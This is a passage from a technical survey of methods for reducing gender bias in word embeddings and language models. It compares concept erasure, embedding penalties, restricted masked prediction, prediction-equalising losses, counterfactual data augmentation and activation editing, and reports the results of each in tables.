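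Real word vectors contain this kind of information. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tested several methods on GloVe vectors for neutral words and words with a strong lean towards one gender. After LEACE, a small neural network still distinguished female-leaning from male-leaning words with 96.3% accuracy. Their own method, which matches the groups' whole distributions and not only their means, reduced accuracy to 51.8%, but kept only 125 of the 300 dimensions. It also lowered the correlation between the vectors' word similarities and human ratings from 0.70 to 0.64, compared with 0.69 after LEACE. Two older nonlinear methods also brought accuracy close to chance, but lowered the correlation to 0.57 and 0.58.

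How complete such erasure looks depends on the classifier used to test it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods with several nonlinear classifiers. Even after the best of these methods was applied, the classifiers could still predict gender from biographies 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance. Their own method reduced accuracy to about chance for every classifier they tried. It also made profession predictions less accurate, but only slightly for representations from a seven-billion-parameter model when the method could use the profession labels. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that methods of this type offer only limited guarantees. It derives a stronger guarantee for an encoder-decoder in which the encoded vectors are independent of gender and the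 decoder can reconstruct the original vectors from them when given the gender.

All these methods edit representations after training. Belrose and colleagues suggest building linear erasure into training, but leave open whether a network would then encode gender nonlinearly. The same question applies to the projection penalty, under which a network could preserve gender information more easily, by encoding it in directions outside B.

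### How much the projection matters

A language model doesn't necessarily use the gender information that a classifier can recover. The projection may matter most for behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained a coreference model with each set of vectors and tested it on sentences in which a pronoun refers to a person identified by occupation. The table gives F1 scores for sentences that follow gender stereotypes and for those that oppose them.

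| Vectors | Follow | Oppose | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 |
| Hard debiasing | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender number | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 |

Removing or reducing the gender projection roughly halved the gap, and scores on ordinary text fell by at most 0.6 points. The rest of the gap may come from the gender information that remained, which the coreference model could have learned to use, or from stereotypes in the coreference training text.

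Coreference is a favourable case, though, because it links occupations to pronouns, the relation the projection measures. A penalty might also help with predicting *he* or *she* after *The nurse said that*, which is a similar task. It would probably do less to reduce a model's tendency to surround *nurse* with other stereotypically female words. The evidence is mixed even for predictions of gendered words, since Qian and colleagues' penalised model became more biased when completing *The doctor is a*.

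It is unclear whether an LSTM relies most on the directions in B. Van der Wal and colleagues reduced bias considerably by deleting three directions, so a few directions may well account for much of the bias. But they found those directions with classifiers rather than word pairs.

Complete removal would also be the wrong goal for a language model, which needs to encode that *pregnant* usually describes a woman and that nurses and receptionists both deal with the public. Zhao and colleagues kept a gender coordinate partly because fields such as medicine need the information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives bounds on how much other information can survive perfect erasure. A penalty that removes the most direct link to *he* and *she* and leaves the rest may be a reasonable compromise, as long as nobody describes the result as gender-neutral.

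Embeddings trained with Bordia and Bowman's penalty would probably fail Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test, though this has not been established. The closest evidence comes from GN-GloVe, whose J_E term is nearly the same penalty. A classifier still recovered 96.53% of the labels from its embeddings. Bordia and Bowman cite Gonen and Goldberg's objection and say that they try to measure debiasing from small changes in the embedding space, but the bias scores they report come from generated text.

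The test would take little compute. One would label neutral words as male or female by their gender projections in a model trained without the penalty, then check whether the same words still form male and female clusters in a penalised model. The Penn Treebank vocabulary has only 10,000 words, so a list as long as Gonen and Goldberg's 1,000 would include many that are rare or only weakly gendered. A shorter list of frequent words would work better. The comparison should be a second unpenalised model trained from a different random start, because retraining alone could make the clusters match the labels less well.

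## Similar penalties in transformer language models

A transformer, like an LSTM, starts by looking up input embeddings, so one could add Bordia and Bowman's penalty to its training with few changes. But the penalised embeddings would determine less of the model's behaviour. Transformers read text in pieces, and the word for a rare occupation may consist of two or three pieces that also occur in unrelated words, so it has no embedding of its own to penalise.

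In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position take in information from other positions, so even a word with its own row in the embedding matrix gets a new vector in every layer and every sentence. In *The nurse lost her keys*, the vector of *nurse* in a later layer may contain the gender of *her*, which is correct information about this nurse and not a stereotype.

Few researchers can afford to train a large transformer from scratch, so they now usually fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further. A penalty added at this stage starts after the model has already learned gender information. In Klein and colleagues' Dutch BERT, for instance, a linear classifier became only slightly better at detecting gender after epoch 20.

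### Penalising the vectors in every layer

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, fine-tuned BERT and four related models with a penalty close to Bordia and Bowman's:

L_bias = Σ_t Σ_x Σ_a (v(a) · E(t, x))²

Here t runs over stereotyped words such as *nurse*, x over sentences that contain t, and a over gendered words such as *she* and *him*. E(t, x) is the vector of t in sentence x at a given layer, and v(a) is the average of a's vectors over many sentences. If a word is split into several tokens, its vector is the average of the token vectors.

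Their fine-tuning has no cross-entropy loss to protect the model's other abilities, so they brought back the kind of term that Bordia and Bowman had dropped from soft debiasing. It penalises the squared distance between the new and original vectors of every word in sentences that contain gendered words. They gave this term a weight of 0.8 and the bias term a weight of 0.2.

Kaneko and Bollegala's bias term uses the vectors of *he* and *she*, not the difference between them, so it removes more than gender. In the earlier two-dimensional example, *he* was at (1.0, 0.3), *she* at (−0.6, 0.3) and *doctor* at (0.3, 0.6). The projection penalty falls to zero once *doctor* reaches (0, 0.6). At that point *doctor* still has a dot product of 0.18 with each pronoun, so the bias term is 0.065, and it reaches zero only at (0, 0). Real models have hundreds of dimensions, so *doctor* would keep most of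 its meaning, but it would lose some of what it shares with both pronouns, such as referring to a person.

The bias measure is SEAT, which applies the WEAT association test to whole sentences. A score of zero means no association. The table gives each result before and after fine-tuning with the penalty on all layers, and the average score on five language tasks.

| Model | Career/family | Maths/arts | Science/arts | Language tasks |
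|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.04 / 0.68 | 0.18 / −0.09 | 0.81 / 0.60 | 75.8 / 74.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.21 / 0.51 | 1.34 / 0.15 | 1.01 / 0.02 | 80.6 / 68.7 |
| ALBERT | 0.30 / 0.16 | 0.48 / 0.02 | 1.12 / 0.18 | 79.2 / 67.5 |
| DistilBERT | 1.26 / 0.70 | 0.31 / −0.83 | 0.74 / −0.66 | 70.9 / 71.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.16 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.10 | 0.04 / 0.15 | 72.0 / 73.6 |

RoBERTa and ALBERT, where bias fell most consistently, also lost about 12 points on the language tasks. Removing gender probably did not cause the loss, because the two models did just as badly (66.5 and 66.7) in a control where Kaneko and Bollegala drew the words for both roles at random from the combined lists.

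In another test, BERT had to judge whether one sentence followed from another. The two were identical except that one named an occupation where the other had a gendered word, and the right answer was always "neutral". The penalty raised the average probability of that answer from 82.3% to 87.8%, and the same random version raised it to 85.8%, nearly two thirds of that gain. The random version sometimes pairs *nurse* with *she* by chance, so it isn't a pure control, but much of the improvement may not depend on choosing the right words.

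Penalising only the first layer is the nearest equivalent to a penalty on input embeddings. For ALBERT, this left an average science/arts score of 0.95 across all layers, compared with 0.24 when the penalty covered every layer. For BERT, the difference was small (0.49 compared with 0.46).

### Hiding gendered words from the model

Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, continued BERT's usual training, in which the model predicts hidden words from the rest of the sentence, but restricted which words it could use. They counted every noun outside a list of gendered words as neutral. When they hid neutral nouns, the model had to predict them without the gendered words, and when they hid gendered words, it had to predict them without the neutral nouns.

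In the sentence *My sister said that the nurse had lost her keys*, the model can't use *sister* or *her* when *nurse* is hidden. When *her* is hidden, it can't use *nurse* or *keys*, but it can still use *sister*. The scheme therefore breaks the link between *nurse* and *her* while continuing to train the agreement between *sister* and *her*. It does this by blocking attention between the positions concerned. Gender information could still reach the hidden position indirectly if a third word, such as *said*, attends to a blocked word at one layer and the hidden position attends to *said* at the next, so the scheme has to block these indirect paths too.

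To this they add a penalty on the scores f that the model gives to paired words before the softmax:

Σ_i |f(x_i) − f(y_i)|

Since f(x) − f(y) equals log(p(x)/p(y)), this is Qian and colleagues' equalising loss with a sum in place of an average. Qian and colleagues applied theirs at every position, even where the context determines the gender, whereas Yarrabelly and colleagues apply theirs only at hidden neutral nouns, where the model has no access to words such as *sister*. First names are not on the list, though, so the penalty can still apply to a preference that *Mary* justifies.

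With this placement, the penalty makes *he* and *she* equally likely in the gap in *the … had lost her keys*, even though neither pronoun fits there. It can affect the choice of pronoun elsewhere only indirectly, for example by making the output vectors of *he* and *she* more alike.

The main test measures the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped version of a sentence from WinoBias, a collection built around occupations and pronouns. A score of 50 means no preference. Working out whom the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world in some sentences and only grammar in others. Each type has a development set and a test set.

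| Model | Knowledge, dev. | Knowledge, test | Grammar, dev. | Grammar, test | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.57 | 53.54 | 60.10 | 60.61 | 57.7 |
| Restricted prediction | 53.28 | 50.76 | 57.07 | 52.27 | 53.3 |
| The same with the penalty | 55.05 | 51.52 | 54.04 | 54.04 | 53.7 |
| Gender labelling | 46.97 | 50.25 | 54.28 | 52.53 | 51.0 |

The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 396, so each has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Over all four sets, restricted prediction lowered the score by 4.4 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding the penalty made the result worse by five cases out of 1,584, so it had no measurable effect on this test. It looked better when the model filled in pronouns in sentences about particular occupations, where *he* and *she* each had a probability close to one half for most occupations.

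The last row shows a different method, which trains the model to label words as male, female or neutral and swaps the labels of gendered words. Its score is the closest to 50, but the model gave both pronouns very low probabilities as the first word before *is a doctor*, so it could hardly favour either.

With the penalty, BERT's score for classifying sentiment rose from 92.6 to 93.4, and its score on a question-answering task stayed at 91.3. Its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 57.6 to 54.1. Yarrabelly and colleagues suspect the training left the model with inconsistent information about the gender of names. On SEAT, three of the six associations moved closer to zero and three moved further away. They conclude that SEAT is not an effective measure of bias in BERT. If they are right, Kaneko and Bollegala's evidence is also weaker.

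### Penalties on the predictions of larger models

Two newer methods penalise unequal predictions and put no direct constraint on the vectors. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, compare what a model predicts after prompts that differ only in the group they mention. If p_1 to p_n are the predicted distributions and p̄ is their average, the loss is

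L = (1/n) Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Suppose a model predicts *doctor* with a probability of 0.8 and *nurse* with 0.2 after a prompt about a man, and the reverse after the same prompt about a woman. The average is then 0.5 for each word and the loss is 0.19. It falls to zero only when the two distributions are the same.

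Unlike the equalising loss, this loss compares the probabilities of all possible next words, so it directly affects which occupation the model predicts after a gendered word.

Lan and colleagues tested the method, called HEIMAT, on BERT and on two models that generate text from left to right, GPT-2 and Llama-2. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet both give the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotype, so the ideal score is again 50. Each cell gives the CrowS-Pairs score for gender, then the StereoSet score.

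| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 / 60.3 | 56.9 / 65.6 | 60.3 / 70.6 |
| CDA | 56.1 / 59.6 | 56.9 / 64.0 | 58.3 / 64.0 |
| Null-space projection | 51.2 / 67.3 | 53.4 / 63.2 | 60.4 / 64.0 |
| HEIMAT | 50.0 / 52.7 | 52.5 / 54.1 | 54.1 / 55.5 |

HEIMAT beat CDA and null-space projection on both tests for all three models, and the average score on a set of language tasks fell by no more than about half a point. These tests don't show whether a model still uses gender where it should. The loss treats every difference between the groups as bias, though Lan and colleagues acknowledge that some differences reflect ordinary knowledge.

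In *LFTF*, Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on prompts such as *The nurse smiled because* to make *he* and *she* equally likely. The loss printed in the paper is P(he) + P(she), which training could minimise by making both pronouns unlikely. Yet in Llama 3 8B, after a prompt about a nurse, the probability of *he* rose from 0.05 to 0.501, while that of *she* went from 0.50 to 0.498. They probably used a loss such as −log P(he) − log P(she), which is lowest when each probability is one half.

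The table gives their results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The first column is the average gap between the probabilities of *he* and *she* after an occupation, where lower is better. The hint score is the probability of the pronoun that matches a *his* or *her* in the prompt, minus the probability of the other pronoun, so higher is better.

| Treatment | Gap | Hint score | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
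| None | 0.33 | 0.53 | 72.4 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.17 | 0.58 | 72.4 |
| Limisiewicz and colleagues' earlier method | 0.45 | 0.79 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 73.0 |
| Fine-tuning the last block of layers | 0.10 | 0.67 | 71.4 |

Fine-tuning all the weights removed both the gap and nearly all use of real gender cues. The equalising loss may have done the same in Qian and colleagues' LSTMs. The general-knowledge score rose slightly, so the damage did not show up in it.

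Changing only the last block looks like a good compromise for Qwen, except that its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 36.9%, which Qin and colleagues call "a slight decline". The same treatment also lowered Llama 3 8B's hint score from 0.53 to 0.39. A plain instruction in the prompt halved Qwen's gap without changing the weights.

A 2023 method by Park and colleagues adds a penalty that makes the embeddings of stereotyped words perpendicular to the gender direction, which is very close to Bordia and Bowman's idea. Qin and colleagues mention this method but did not include it in their comparison.

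### CDA and edited activations

CDA is easy to apply to a trained model by continuing its training on text with the gendered words swapped. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) reports that this reduced BERT's bias score between *he* and *she* from 1.27 to 0.08. The score is based on the probabilities BERT gives to hidden words.

Studies disagree about whether counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) harms language modelling. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, measured how often a model prefers a meaningful completion to a meaningless one. For BERT, this fell from 79.9% to 68.4% after CDA. It fell only to 78.7% when a larger model first rewrote the swapped sentences with more context and the team discarded the 30% with the highest uncertainty under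 BERT. The stereotype scores were also slightly better. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, found no loss from plain CDA on the same measure, averaged over five models. Parihar and colleagues trained for more than 75 passes through a collection of news commentary, so the length of training or the choice of text may explain the drop they found.

Drechsel and Herbold ran the broadest of these comparisons, with seven models and 17 variants, including the unchanged model. They ranked the variants on StereoSet and SEAT and converted the average rank to a score where higher is better. Null-space projection scored 0.67, CDA 0.44, LEACE 0.36 and the unchanged model 0.17. LEACE is designed to change the vectors as little as possible, which makes its low score less surprising.

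Their own method, GRADIEND, compares the weight changes that would make a model predict *she* in a sentence with those that would make it predict *he*, and learns a single adjustment to the weights from them. GRADIEND scored 0.46 alone and 0.88 with null-space projection, the best result. CDA with null-space projection scored 0.75. Changing the weights and editing the activations evidently remove partly different things.

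Results from separate papers are hard to combine. For BERT with null-space projection, Lan and colleagues report a StereoSet score of 67.3, which is worse than untreated BERT, while Parihar and colleagues report 49.2, which is almost ideal. But Parihar and colleagues' model ranked meaningful completions above meaningless ones only 50.3% of the time, which is close to chance.

In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) applied null-space projection to the last hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and had the model complete sentences such as *The nurse was*. The goal was for each sentence to contain both an assertive word, such as *confident*, and a caring one, such as *supportive*. After projection, 95% of the sentences contained neither, and he concludes that removing gender had eliminated almost all such words. However, untreated GPT-4o used neither in 87% of its sentences,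 and he gives no figure for untreated Llama 3.1 8B. After fine-tuning on 750 example sentences, 99.9% of the completed sentences contained both, but every example had one word of each kind, so the model had only to learn that pattern.

None of these comparisons includes a penalty on the vectors themselves, so they can't show how Kaneko and Bollegala's method would rank. The studies also provide no evidence that developers of current large models use embedding penalties.

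A penalty applied before a model's final training might not last, because that training also changes how the model treats gender. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) followed one model through three stages of this training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When the model had to imagine a person in a given occupation, the odds that it chose a woman were 2.3 times those of the original model after the first stage, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. By the end, it chose women more often than their share of the workforce in all but the most male-dominated occupations. The odds still varied enormously between occupations. The odds for a carpenter were 0.006 times those for an artist, while the odds for a secretary were 8.2 times those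 for an artist.
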